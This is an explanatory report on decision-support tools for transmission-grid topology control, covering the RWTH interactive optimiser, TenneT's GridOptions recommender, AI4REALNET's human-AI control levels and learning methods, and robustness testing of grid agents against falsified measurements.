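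enliteAI has continued with decision support. FFG's *Energy*, a project record from the Austrian research funding agency, describes a system that the company planned to develop between April 2024 and April 2026, mainly for operational planning. The record repeats the potential saving of up to 60% but adds that existing methods cannot achieve it on a large scale. Since November 2025, according to FFG's *AI-State-Estimation*, enliteAI has also been a partner in a three-year project for the municipal utility in Kapfenberg, where a program trained with RL is to recommend switching and the use of flexible devices. This is a local distribution grid with so few measurements that the partners first have to install more and estimate the rest. LF Energy's *AINETUS* names the company as a contributor to open-source assistant software that grew out of the European project AI4REALNET. None of the three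 describes a TSO using the 2023 assistant.

### What an optimiser leaves out

Operators may reject a plan for reasons that no power-flow simulation would reveal. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on topological actions. Only four fit directly into the kind of optimisation model that German TSOs use: limits on current and voltage, the same limits in neighbouring and lower-voltage grids, the requirement that the grid stay connected, and scheduled equipment outages.

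The other ten are harder to include:

- **Electrical limits:** short-circuit currents and the stability of the system.
- **Equipment:** wear, and the service life of switches.
- **Work:** the effort of checking an action, the effort of carrying it out, and whether operators or maintenance staff are available.
- **Other plans:** the order of the switching steps, topological actions already planned for later, and the procedure for restoring the grid after a blackout.

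Some of these are matters of degree, such as how much wear is too much. Others are complicated if-then rules or depend on data that the planning software doesn't have. They can conflict with a good power-flow solution. For example, a TSO restores its grid after a blackout in a prepared order, and a substation split to relieve a line may no longer fit the procedure. TSOs mostly avoid such problems by staying close to a default topology that has worked for years, because any change to it must pass all the checks again.

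Other researchers have found the same gap. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026) compiles such constraints from interviews with experts at European TSOs. NESO, the public body that runs Great Britain's transmission system, commissioned interviews with six software vendors and nine TSOs for its review of the field, *Network Topology Optimisation*. The review concludes that topology optimisation programs calculate with much less context than operators have, and that their interfaces are not yet developed enough for control rooms.

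### How an operator edits the plan

Gardner and colleagues let the operator supply the missing constraints by changing the options open to the optimiser. Their optimiser does not set each switch separately. It chooses one complete topology for each hour from a prepared set, together with the redispatch and other measures that go with it. In a simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\tau,\,u}\ \sum_{t} C(\tau_t,u_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \tau_t\in\mathcal{T}_t,$$

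where *τ<sub>t</sub>* is the topology in hour *t*, *u<sub>t</sub>* stands for the other measures, *C* is their cost, and 𝒯<sub>t</sub> is the set of topologies allowed in that hour. Limits on the grid and on how fast power plants can change their output also apply.

After the first run, the operator sees which topology the optimiser chose for each hour and can open a diagram of any affected substation before and after the change. The operator can fix a topology, which reduces 𝒯<sub>t</sub> to that single member, or forbid one, which removes it from the set. The operator can also create a new topology by adding an action at a neighbouring substation, or by clicking a line in the diagram to move it to the other busbar. For each hour, the next run can keep the topology, choose from a shortlist, or search the whole set again. It reuses most of the earlier calculations and does the slowest ones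 only for topologies the operator edited.

The prototype does not yet show everything the operator would need to make these decisions. Gardner and colleagues want it to display the flows after the worst single failure, but so far it shows flows only for the intact grid. It also does not show short-circuit levels, one of the constraints the optimiser leaves out, so an operator would need another tool to check them.

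### From 76 switching actions to 10

Gardner and colleagues demonstrated the interface on a 120-node grid modelled on the German transmission grid expected in 2037, using the first 12 hours of a day in late December. With topological actions allowed, the optimiser's objective value was 47.3% lower than with the other measures alone. The financial saving is not exactly 47.3%, because the objective counts each unit of curtailed renewable power at more than its actual cost.

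The plan used four topologies, numbered 28, 35, 46 and 48, and switched between them nine times. From the sixth hour on, it alternated between 28 and 46. The nine changes required 76 topological actions, not counting those needed to enter the first topology and leave the last. The researchers did not expect operators to accept so much switching and checking.

They suspected that 28 and 46 were nearly interchangeable, since demand and generation probably changed little in those hours. To test this, they ran the optimiser twice more, once with 28 fixed from the sixth hour and once with 46. The objective value rose by at most 0.5%, and 46 did slightly better. They then made these changes:

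1. They fixed topology 46 for hours 6 to 12.
2. They replaced topology 35 in hour 5 with 46 as well.
3. They used topology 48 in hour 1, as in hours 2 and 3.
4. They edited topology 48 so that one substation kept the same arrangement as in the other topologies.

The final plan had 10 topological actions, 86.8% fewer than the first. Its objective value was only 0.2% worse, and it kept almost all the benefit of switching. The optimiser had alternated between two topologies for a tiny gain, evidently because its objective did not penalise switching enough.

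Power plants can change their output only so fast, so a different topology in one hour affects what they can do in the next. The optimiser therefore has to run again after an edit to account for effects on other hours. In hour 7, for example, the cost fell sharply even though the topology was 46 both before and after the editing.

Even the edited plan might require too many simultaneous actions for a control room. It uses the modified topology 48 for three hours and topology 46 for the other nine, so all ten actions fall at the same hour boundary. NESO describes the usual manual practice, in Britain and elsewhere, as one action prepared in advance, or in rare cases two. It estimates that preparing two or three could save a further 1–3% of its balancing costs, up to about £75 million a year. University studies have found savings of up to 50%, but NESO considers that they require too many simultaneous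 actions to be practical for operators.

The ten actions also need an order, which the hourly plan does not provide. Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Reconfiguration*, show why order matters using a five-node grid, where the aim is to split a substation and change the output of the power plants. Changing the output first loads one line to 112% of its limit, while splitting the substation first loads another to 105%. The safe sequence is to change the output partway, to a level that suits both topologies, then split the substation, and then complete the change in output.

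Morsy and colleagues built an optimiser that finds such sequences by itself, checking every intermediate state with a full power-flow model. It worked on test grids of up to 1,354 nodes and cut operating costs by up to 18.4% compared with no switching. The order of switching is on the RWTH list of constraints that do not fit directly into an optimiser, so a better model may be all that is needed to include some of those constraints.

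The same is true of the number of switching actions. A year earlier, *Bestimmung praxistauglicher Schaltzustandswechsel im Übertragungsnetz* (Preuschoff, Zirkel and Moser, 2025) had presented an optimiser that spreads switching over time and limits the effort mathematically, so much of the improvement from 76 actions to 10 might have been possible without any editing. The exception is the modified topology 48, which was not in the optimiser's original set. A harder test of the interface would use a constraint that nobody has modelled, such as a restoration procedure.

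### Choosing from a list or changing the problem

Suppose a switch at one substation needs a technician on site, and none is available until noon. If four of the five suggestions on enliteAI's list involve that substation, the operator can use only the fifth, even if it is poor. If all five do, the operator has to find a remedy alone. The preference setting would not help, because it changes how much the agent switches across the whole grid. With the RWTH interface, the operator can forbid those actions until noon, and the optimiser will search for the best plan without them.

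Editing is more work for the operator, who has to notice the conflict, know how to express it and wait for another run. Gardner and colleagues give no times for the runs or the editing. Editing suits planning several hours ahead, whereas a short list is more practical when a line has just failed. Editing also relies on the operator's memory. If nobody thinks of the technician, the edited plan is as unworkable as the original, and it may get less scrutiny because a person has already reviewed it.

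A list of suggestions can be more useful if its entries differ in ways that matter to the operator. Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025) developed a method that generates deliberately varied topologies and uses an expert's feedback to guide the next set. In case studies on grids with 57 and 118 nodes, feedback improved the suggestions. The operator could influence the search just by reacting to proposals, without editing substations one by one.

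Neither the enliteAI paper nor the RWTH paper reports a controlled trial with operators. *InnOpTEM*, a report on the German project that funded the RWTH work, mentions workshops with operational planners and control-room operators, but these were held to collect requirements. In the December example, the researchers themselves judged that 76 actions were too many, and apparently they also edited the plan. They knew how the optimiser worked and were under no time pressure. An operator on shift might not realise that two topologies are interchangeable, or might spend an hour removing switching actions that an automatic limit would have removed in the first run.

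## GridOptions: a recommendation tool in TenneT's control room

Unlike the enliteAI and RWTH prototypes, which ran on simulated grids, GridOptions is in use in the control room of TenneT, the Dutch TSO. It recommends switching actions for the following day. Its developers come from TenneT, TU Delft and Artelys, the company that ranked first in the 2023 competition. The tool only assists operators, who choose among its proposals and carry out the switching themselves.

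### Next-day congestion in Groningen and Drenthe

*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with limited capacity. Land there is cheap, so developers have asked to connect many solar parks. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Toplogical Remedial Actions in Power Grids using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Groeneveld, 2024), a master's thesis written at TenneT, places the area in the northern provinces of Groningen and Drenthe. Generation now affects power flows more than consumption does, and operators have to intervene more often. Congestion in the Netherlands has also led to refused connections, postponed maintenance and higher spending on redispatch.

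Each evening, TenneT's operators use forecasts of generation and consumption to check the next day's grid. At that point they can wait about an hour for advice.

The first version of the tool covers nine substations where operators can open or close busbar couplers, the switches that join a substation's busbars. Opening a coupler splits the substation. The tool considers only topologies with at most three open couplers and at least two lines or transformers on each busbar. It combines these topologies into strategies, schedules that set the topology for every hour of the day.

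Even a small area allows a huge number of schedules. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) uses TenneT's data for one heavily congested day, with 39,180 topologies available in each of ten hours and about half as many in each of the other fourteen. If any available topology can be chosen each hour, there are about 10<sup>106</sup> possible schedules.

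GridOptions tries to keep five things low:

- the loading of the lines with everything in service, known as N-0;
- the highest loading after the loss of any single element (N-1);
- the number of times the topology changes during the day;
- the number of open couplers;
- the amount of switching at each change.

The last three represent drawbacks that a power-flow calculation does not include. Groeneveld explains that frequent switching makes equipment failures more likely and that complicated topologies increase the risk of mistakes.

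### From all topologies to a set of schedules

The program first calculates the flows for every permitted topology in every hour. To do this quickly, it uses the DC approximation, which ignores losses and voltage differences. The flow on a line between substations *i* and *j* is then

$$f_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{x_{ij}},$$

where *θ* is the phase angle of the voltage at each end and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Because the equation is linear, the program doesn't have to start again for each possible failure. If line *k* goes out of service, the new flow on line *ℓ* is

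$$f_\ell' = f_\ell + L_{\ell k}\,f_k,$$

where *L<sub>ℓk</sub>* is the fixed share of line *k*'s power that moves to line *ℓ*. With three identical parallel lines, for example, it is one half. Similar factors give the effect of splitting a busbar. The program also discards in advance any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

There are still too many topologies to combine into schedules, so the next step keeps those that last longest. Viebahn and colleagues call it "Tetris selection", after the video game. For each hour, the program takes the topologies that keep the loading within limits and counts how many consecutive hours each one does so. It selects the one that lasts longest, then finds the hour that the fewest selected topologies cover and adds the longest-lasting topology available for that hour. It repeats this until every hour has a minimum number of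 candidates. A topology that works for only one hour can therefore still be selected, but only if that hour has few alternatives.

The third step builds a graph in which each node is a selected topology at a particular hour. Links lead from each hour to the next, and each link's score is a weighted sum of the five objectives. Staying in the same topology requires no switching but may mean higher loading. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, then finds the path through the day with the lowest total score.

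Because no single set of weights suits every operator or every day, the program draws many sets at random and keeps several of the best-scoring paths for each. It also adds every topology that could stay in place all day.

### A small example

Suppose a day has four periods and the grid has four possible topologies. Topology A has all couplers closed, and each of the others has one coupler open. The table gives the highest N-1 loading in each period, as a percentage of the limit.

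| Topology | Night | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 108 | 121 | 103 |
| B | 84 | 90 | 98 | 86 |
| C | 104 | 93 | 82 | 101 |
| D | 101 | 103 | 88 | 90 |

Tetris selection would pick B first, because it stays within the limits all day. C works only in the morning and at midday, and D only from midday on.

For simplicity, let the cost of a schedule be the sum of the four loadings plus a penalty *λ* for each change of topology.

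| Schedule | Changes | Highest loading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B all day | 0 | 98% | 358 |
| B, with C at midday | 2 | 90% | 342 + 2*λ* |
| B, then D from midday | 1 | 90% | 352 + *λ* |

Keeping B all day needs no switching but leaves a margin of only 2% at midday, which a small error in the solar forecast could use up. Using C at midday lowers the highest loading to 90% but requires two changes. This schedule scores better if *λ* is below 8. An operator with a quiet shift and doubts about the forecast might prefer switching to C, while one who expects a busy day might keep B.

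The schedule with D never has the lowest weighted sum, because it beats keeping B all day only if *λ* is below 6 and beats using C only if *λ* is above 10. But many operators would probably like it best, since it has the same highest loading as the schedule with C and needs one fewer change. A weighted sum can miss such compromises however many sets of weights the program tries. Keeping several paths for each set helps. At *λ* = 8, the schedule with D comes third, only 2 points behind the first two.

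### Good schedules that differ from each other

The random weights produce far more schedules than an operator could read, and many are nearly the same. GridOptions narrows them down with a form of quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for a set of solutions that are all good but differ in features the designer has chosen. In GridOptions, these features are which substations an operator would have to switch and when. The MapElites program by Westerbeck and colleagues uses the same idea.

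GridOptions first clusters schedules that use the same set of topologies, whatever their timing. It then groups the clusters by the substations involved, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best schedule for each objective, the one with the best average, and a few with the fewest changes. This leaves about 20 to 30 schedules for the day.

Grouping by substation helps when operators cannot use one substation that day, because a list drawn from several groups is more likely to contain a good schedule that does not involve it.

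Finally, the program checks the remaining schedules with a full AC load-flow calculation, which includes losses and voltages. It uses PowerFactory, commercial software that TenneT already uses in operation, so operators can compare the results with figures they see elsewhere. The check can expose schedules that looked good only because of the approximation, but it can't recover schedules that the approximation wrongly ruled out.

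Operators see the results in a web dashboard. A table shows each schedule hour by hour, with its highest N-0 and N-1 loadings, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red cells mark high loadings. Operators can also look up the loading of individual lines after each possible failure, or open a diagram of a substation with its changed switches. The dashboard also shows which elements operators cannot switch remotely.

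### Search instead of a trained agent

The first version of GridOptions relies on search and optimisation, and none of these steps uses RL or any other machine learning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a TSO's control room. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as AI, since NESO's review found topology optimisation partly developed and in operation at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States.

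The GridOptions team did not use an RL agent, although they knew the L2RPN competitions well. Jan Viebahn of TenneT had discussed the contests in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, 2022), written with colleagues including Antoine Marot and Benjamin Donnot of RTE, and Artelys had its own RL agent from the 2023 competition. The team probably did without one because the task did not need it. With nine substations and an hour available, a computer can work through all the permitted topologies.

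Data is another obstacle for trained agents. *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026), a talk by Artelys at the École Polytechnique, names two main challenges in moving from the competition to a control room: building datasets to train and validate the models, and supplying the models with data in operation. GridOptions avoids the first challenge but still needs grid models and forecasts, and much of its software is there to supply them.

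TenneT's choice shows that a TSO could put a useful recommender into service before anyone had made a trained agent reliable enough. It doesn't show that RL would have done worse, because nobody has compared the two on the same days. Like the competition agents, GridOptions narrows the options first and simulates them before choosing. Viebahn and colleagues mention that machine learning, such as enliteAI's work, might speed up later versions. A neural network would then find promising candidates for a simulator to check, as in the best competition agents.

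### What the tool achieved, and why the list is fixed

According to Viebahn and colleagues, strategies with few changes and few switched substations can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. If a line would reach 115% of its limit after the worst failure, a 10% reduction leaves it overloaded at about 104%, and a 20% reduction brings it to 92%. In one published example, switching two substations in the morning removed the overloads in every hour but one.

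Viebahn and colleagues give little evidence for the figure. They do not say how many days they examined or how much redispatch TenneT avoided. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but they do not show the comparison and leave a detailed analysis for a separate article.

Every evening, the version in the control room runs the AC load-flow check on a fixed shortlist of strategies, using the new day's forecasts, and shows the results. The developers search for new strategies separately, using a large set of past days. They go through new strategies with the operators before updating the shortlist, for example once a month.

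One reason is that the flow calculations for all topologies and the AC check could keep operators waiting too long. The other is that an operator has to think through an unfamiliar strategy before using it on a real grid, and 20 or 30 new ones every evening would be too many. With a stable list, operators get to know the strategies. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some operators observed using GridOptions skipped the substation diagrams because they already knew which switches to change.

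The shortlist also moves much of the human checking to the calmer monthly review, where operators and developers can discuss whether a strategy would interfere with maintenance or be awkward to reverse. In the evening, the operator only has to decide whether a known strategy suits the next day. This protects against unthinking approval better than asking a tired operator to judge a new proposal in two minutes.

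However, the list may not include the best strategy for an unusual day. A storm or an unexpected outage can produce flows unlike those of the past days used in the search, and operators most need new ideas on such days. TenneT could reduce this problem by running the full search only when every strategy on the list leaves an overload.

### Evaluative AI

The developers describe GridOptions as "evaluative AI", an approach that the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most explainable AI recommends an option and explains why, and the user accepts or rejects it. An evaluative system may filter out unlikely options, but the user decides which of the others to examine and requests the evidence for and against each. In GridOptions, the evidence for a strategy might be that it reduces the highest loading from 110% to 90%, and the evidence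 against it might be that it opens three couplers and changes the topology four times.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect that offering several strategies will limit both over-reliance and under-reliance. Operators can't simply approve a single answer, and have to compare the strategies' advantages and drawbacks to choose one. An operator who distrusts one strategy can pick another instead of ignoring the tool.

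Experiments support the first expectation better than the second. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two behavioural experiments on the approach. Participants who received evidence for and against several hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They ignored good advice slightly more often than that group, but much less often than participants who received only explanations and no recommendation. The experiments did not test GridOptions, so the balance between these effects could be different among grid operators.

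Evaluating several options also takes longer than accepting one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes the approach as suitable for experts who make important decisions and have time to explore. An operator planning the next day fits that description, but a single good recommendation may be more useful to one who has ten minutes left to deal with an overloaded line.

GridOptions only partly follows Miller's idea. Operators can compare the strategies it lists, but they cannot enter one of their own and see the evidence for and against it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding this so that operators could test their assumptions and keep learning. The tool also does not quantify uncertainty. A loading of 98% looks acceptable in the table whether the forecast is reliable or poor. Since all the strategies depend on the same forecast, comparing them will not reveal an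 error in it.

Showing the loadings instead of a verdict leaves room for the operators' judgement. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, reports that operators may temporarily accept an N-1 loading of 100–120%. Where two parallel lines share the power, this means using 50–60% of their combined capacity, so neither is overloaded unless the other fails. Operators allow more leeway for overhead lines, which cool better than underground cables. An operator might therefore reasonably prefer a simple strategy that reaches 104% for an hour to a complicated one that stays at 95%, but a program that recommended only strategies within the limits would not offer the simple one.

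### Faster search and a wider scope

In 2026, Groeneveld and colleagues from TenneT, Artelys and VU Amsterdam developed an exact method that avoids having to guess weights. It finds every best trade-off between four objectives: the highest N-1 loading, the number of open couplers, the number of changes, and the hours spent outside the normal topology, in which all couplers are closed. A trade-off is best if no other schedule improves one objective without worsening another.

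The method treats consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. A day of 24 hours contains only 300 possible blocks. For each way *M* of dividing the day into blocks, the lowest achievable loading is

$$\max_{B\in M}\ \min_{g}\ \max_{t\in B}\ \rho(g,t),$$

where *ρ*(*g*,*t*) is the highest N-1 loading of topology *g* in hour *t*. Because only the worst hour of the day counts, the program can choose the best topology for each block separately. With at most five changes a day and three open couplers, the formula in the paper gives about 3.3 million cases to check, instead of 10<sup>106</sup>. Once the program had the flows for all topologies, it solved the congested day in under three minutes.

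On that day, the normal topology's N-1 loading was at least 100% in every hour and 144% in the worst. The best schedule reduced the highest loading to about 80%, with five changes and up to three open couplers. Other schedules stayed below 100% with a single change. This is a much larger improvement than 10–20%, but it was calculated for only one day, using the DC approximation without an AC check.

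The exact method found 83 different trade-offs, which about 164 million schedules could achieve, so operators have a good chance of finding an equally good schedule that also meets a requirement missing from the model. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining and changing them, found only 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and none of its schedules removed all the overloads. GridOptions might miss some trade-offs too, because it samples weights at random, but Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare it with the exact method. The exact method cannot yet include the amount of switching at each change, which depends on pairs of successive topologies. The graph in GridOptions handles this easily because each link joins two topologies.

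Calculating the flows for all topologies is still slow, and the number of topologies grows steeply with every added substation. No program could calculate them all for a grid like the larger one that Westerbeck and colleagues studied. A wider area would therefore need a method that examines only some of the topologies, whether evolutionary or learned.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), the latest published account, describes GridOptions as still deployed and still giving only one-way advice, and proposes designs for two-way teamwork. In 2025 the tool's users were TenneT's eight senior operators, and it was a separate program with a simple interface, so it added another screen to the control room. Viebahn and colleagues want to integrate it with the other tools and extend it to more of the grid, to outage planning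 and to decisions closer to real time. They also plan to add line switching, redispatch and phase-shifting transformers, which push power from one line to another.

Faster search would remove only one of the two reasons for the fixed shortlist, because operators would still need time to understand new strategies. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that the tool could alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before. They also call for a comprehensive risk assessment as a first step towards meeting the EU's AI Act. Viebahn and colleagues propose testing strategies afterwards against measurements of the real grid, because the forecasts are usually flawed. Such tests could show how often a strategy that looked safe the evening before would have been safe on the day.

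## AI4REALNET: a European project on shared human-AI control

RTE, TenneT and enliteAI also work together in AI4REALNET ("AI for REAL-world NETwork operation"), a research project that covers power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under €4 million, according to slides that its coordinator, Ricardo Bessa of the Portuguese institute INESC TEC, prepared for LF Energy, a foundation that hosts open-source energy software.

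Two of AI4REALNET's six use cases concern the grid. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the first is an assistant that finds and manages congestion. The second moves this assistant from the simulator to real conditions, where it has to alert the operator when it lacks the data to run fully autonomously. The project therefore includes both assistants and autonomous agents, and tries to define something between the two.

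### Three levels of control

*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists three levels of control: full human control, co-learning between human and AI, and "trustworthy full AI-based control". The conceptual framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues describes what the human and the AI do at each level.

| Level | The AI | The operator |
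|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted human control | Gathers and combines information, and may propose actions | Carries out every action |
| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts | Does the same, in parallel with the AI |
| Full AI control | Runs simple functions without approval | Combines these functions to complete a task, and takes over if one fails |

GridOptions is at the first level. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want to explore the others only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

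Joint decision-making would be difficult on a grid because two remedies that each work alone can fail when combined. If an operator splits a substation while the agent changes a power plant's output to relieve the same line, the two actions together may overload another line. The framework therefore requires the operator and the AI to tell each other who is doing what, when and how. According to the framework, co-learning may also require less automation, with the AI giving specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify. In practice, the middle level may closely resemble a recommender that learns from the operator's reactions.

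At the third level, an autonomous function might keep every line in a zone within its limit, as RTE's NAZA controllers already do. The framework goes further by allowing such functions to be black boxes that operators ideally never have to open. If one fails, the operator has to fall back to a lower level of automation and control the grid in detail, which is the handover Bainbridge warned about.

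The framework also includes a regulatory officer who checks that final decisions comply with standards. Nobody could check every switching action in the minutes before a line disconnects, so on a grid the officer would have to approve the rules in advance or examine the records afterwards.

### What the operator learns from the AI

The project's main answer to the loss of skills is that the AI should keep teaching the operator. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, list four things that operators need an accurate picture of: the network, the AI's abilities and limits, the effect of their decisions on colleagues, and their own habits. An assistant can improve this picture in several ways, which would look something like this in a control room:

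- **Explanation:** the assistant shows that splitting a substation works because it moves power to a parallel line with spare capacity.
- **Exploration:** the operator enters a switching action of their own and compares its effects with those of the recommended one.
- **Animation:** the assistant prompts the operator to think, for example by asking whether a recommendation agrees with what they know about the area.
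- **Mirroring:** the assistant points out that the operator has chosen redispatch in nine of the last ten cases, although switching would have been enough in six.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues find that GridOptions supports decisions but does not directly address learning, trust or motivation. They suggest adding questions and mirroring to it. Koster and colleagues proposed designs for two-way teamwork at TenneT that address the same gap.

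Mirroring may be the most useful of these, but operators may also like it the least, because their employer could use the same records to assess them. If they expect that, they may start choosing whatever the assistant recommends.

All of these prompts take time, which operators have on some occasions and not on others. Mussi and colleagues use a quantity called the last time to decide, the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline:

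$$\text{last time to decide}=\text{deadline}-\text{lead time of the action}.$$

Suppose a forecast shows an overload at 9:00. A power station needs 90 minutes to change its output, so the operator has to order the change by 7:30. A switching action takes five minutes, so it can wait until 8:55. At 7:00 the operator has half an hour to explore both options. After 7:30 only switching remains, and by 8:50 a question about the operator's habits would be a nuisance. An assistant that calculated these times could hold back its questions when a decision is due soon.

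Mussi and colleagues also argue that current decision-support systems often leave people with more monotonous monitoring. They want the operator's share of the work to be meaningful in itself, not just whatever the AI cannot do.

### What the AI learns from the operator

CORDIS lists several ways an agent could learn from people but does not explain how they would work in a control room. The basic ideas behind these methods are well established.

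In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy recorded decisions. For each recorded state of the grid, training raises the probability that a neural network gives to the action an expert took. This treats every other action as equally wrong, even when two would have worked almost equally well. "Soft labels" avoid the problem by giving each action a share of the credit, for example according to the highest line loading *ρ<sub>a</sub>* that would remain after it:

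$$p(a)=\frac{e^{-\rho_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{-\rho_b/\tau}},$$

where the constant *τ* determines how strongly the labels favour the best action. Suppose three actions would leave the most loaded line at 90%, 91% and 105% of its limit. With *τ* at 0.05, they receive 54%, 44% and 3% of the credit. The agent learns that the first two are close alternatives, which is what a recommender needs in order to offer a choice. CORDIS reports that a soft-label agent developed in the project outperformed agents trained with deep RL.

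But labels calculated by a simulator don't capture knowledge that only operators have. An agent that imitates operators' decisions could learn some of that knowledge, but it could also learn their habit of using only a few dozen familiar actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what the expert was aiming for. It assumes that the operator's choices maximise some unknown reward, often a weighted sum

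$$r(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+w_2\phi_2(s,a)+\dots,$$

where each *φ* measures something about the action, such as its cost or the amount of switching, and the weights *w* are unknown. The program looks for weights under which the operator's choices score better than the alternatives. If an operator pays €4,000 for redispatch when splitting two substations would also have cleared the overload, the program may conclude that avoiding those two splits was worth at least €4,000 to the operator.

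The operator may also have overlooked the switching action, or known that a switch was faulty. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a program that picks the wrong one will make poor recommendations in new situations. The project's publications on CORDIS include theoretical work on reducing this ambiguity by also observing suboptimal experts. This could be practical in a control room, where people have different levels of experience.

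Preference learning asks for comparisons. The operator chooses between two plans, A and B, and the program adjusts a score *R* so that it predicts such choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

If plan A scores 1 point higher than plan B, the program predicts a 73% chance that the operator will choose A. If the operator chooses B, training lowers the score of plans like A and raises the score of plans like B. This takes little effort from the operator, but the data accumulate slowly. One choice every evening gives only 365 a year, and few of them will concern storms or double outages.

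All three methods also depend on operators thinking for themselves. If an operator approves a recommendation without looking at it, the agent will treat the approval as evidence that the recommendation was good and will make similar ones more often. Over-reliance would then spoil the data meant to improve the agent. A developer could reduce this problem by giving more weight to decisions in which the operator compared or edited several options.

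Co-learning is still mostly a research aim, and Mussi and colleagues write that real-world examples of it are limited. The most specific interactive method in the CORDIS report is an evolutionary search that a person can steer, but it is for dividing airspace into sectors, not for managing grids.

### From a warning to a decision

The operator would work with the agents through InteractiveAI, the project's version of hypervision. According to the LF Energy slides, its four main functions are a live view of the grid that the operator can zoom into, a timeline with the history of events, notifications about risks, and suggestions from the AI. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes the sequence of work that InteractiveAI has to support.

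Suppose it is 13:00 and the forecast shows that strong wind will overload a line at 15:00. The operator opens a notification and zooms in on the area. The timeline shows that a neighbouring line went out for maintenance that morning, which explains why the power has moved.

The operator then asks for a remedy. The agent recommends splitting a substation, predicts that this will reduce the line's loading from 108% to 93%, and gives its confidence in the recommendation. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for more information or an explanation, or look for another action, either with an agent that helps them explore or by hand in a power-flow program.

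In this example, the operator knows that the maintenance crew expects to finish at 14:30. The line would then be back in service before the overload, so waiting may be the best decision. If InteractiveAI records that the operator rejected the split but not why, the agent could wrongly learn to avoid splitting that substation.

### The AINETUS software

The project has combined its grid software in a package called AINETUS ("AI for safety-critical NEtwork infrastrUctureS"). The LF Energy slides show how the parts fit together. Grid2Op takes the place of the real grid. The assistant contains several RL agents that look for remedial actions. It also contains alarm functions that estimate uncertainty and predict when an agent will fail, using methods like those developed after the 2023 competition. InteractiveAI presents the results to the operator. Software connectors let developers plug in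 a different agent without rebuilding the interface.

The distributed RL agents divide the grid by grouping the parts of its state and the actions that strongly affect each other, so that each agent has a smaller problem to learn. In a hierarchical design, a high-level agent sets a goal and lower-level agents work out the steps. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an instruction to reduce the load in one region by 20%, with an explanation of how starting local generators and rerouting power would achieve it.

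They argue that such designs are more transparent because each decision is simpler. That is probably true of a single decision, but an action that looks sensible in one region can overload a line in the next. The operator also has to understand how the parts fit together, which simpler parts do not guarantee.

AINETUS also includes a neural network that calculates power flows quickly. Its developers train it without solved examples, by penalising results that break a law of physics. The power *p<sub>i</sub>* that enters the grid at substation *i* has to equal the total that leaves it on the lines, so training can minimise

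$$\sum_i\Big(p_i-\sum_j f_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where *f<sub>ij</sub>* is the flow from substation *i* to substation *j*. This condition alone does not determine the flows in a meshed grid. If 90 MW can travel from one substation to another directly or through a third, any division between the two routes satisfies it, although with identical lines the real division is 60 to 30. A solver of this kind therefore also has to include the relation between flows and voltage angles that GridOptions uses.

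### How the project measures robustness and resilience

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out plans for two validation campaigns. According to CORDIS, the protocol contains 62 measures and 12 scenarios. Some of the measures concern workload, trust and usability, so they require human participants. Tjhay and colleagues developed technical measures for grid agents. They define robustness as the ability to keep performing when the input data are disturbed, and resilience as the ability to recover afterwards.

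Their tests leave the simulated grid alone and falsify only the measurements that the agent receives. They used three sources of false data:

- **Random errors:** at each step there is a set chance that one measurement becomes wrong. In a fifth of cases it drops to zero. The error lasts for half an hour on average.
- **Small targeted changes:** at every step, a program changes measurements by up to 10% so that the agent's best action looks less attractive.
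- **A learned attacker:** a second RL agent learns when to interfere and how. It can set up to three values to zero or to a very large number, or make small changes that push the agent towards a particular action.

One measure of robustness is the lost reward,

$$\sum_{k}R^{u}_{k}-\sum_{k}R^{p}_{k},$$

where *R<sup>u</sup><sub>k</sub>* is the reward at step *k* with correct data and *R<sup>p</sup><sub>k</sub>* the reward with false data. Others count the steps before a blackout and the decisions that the false data changed.

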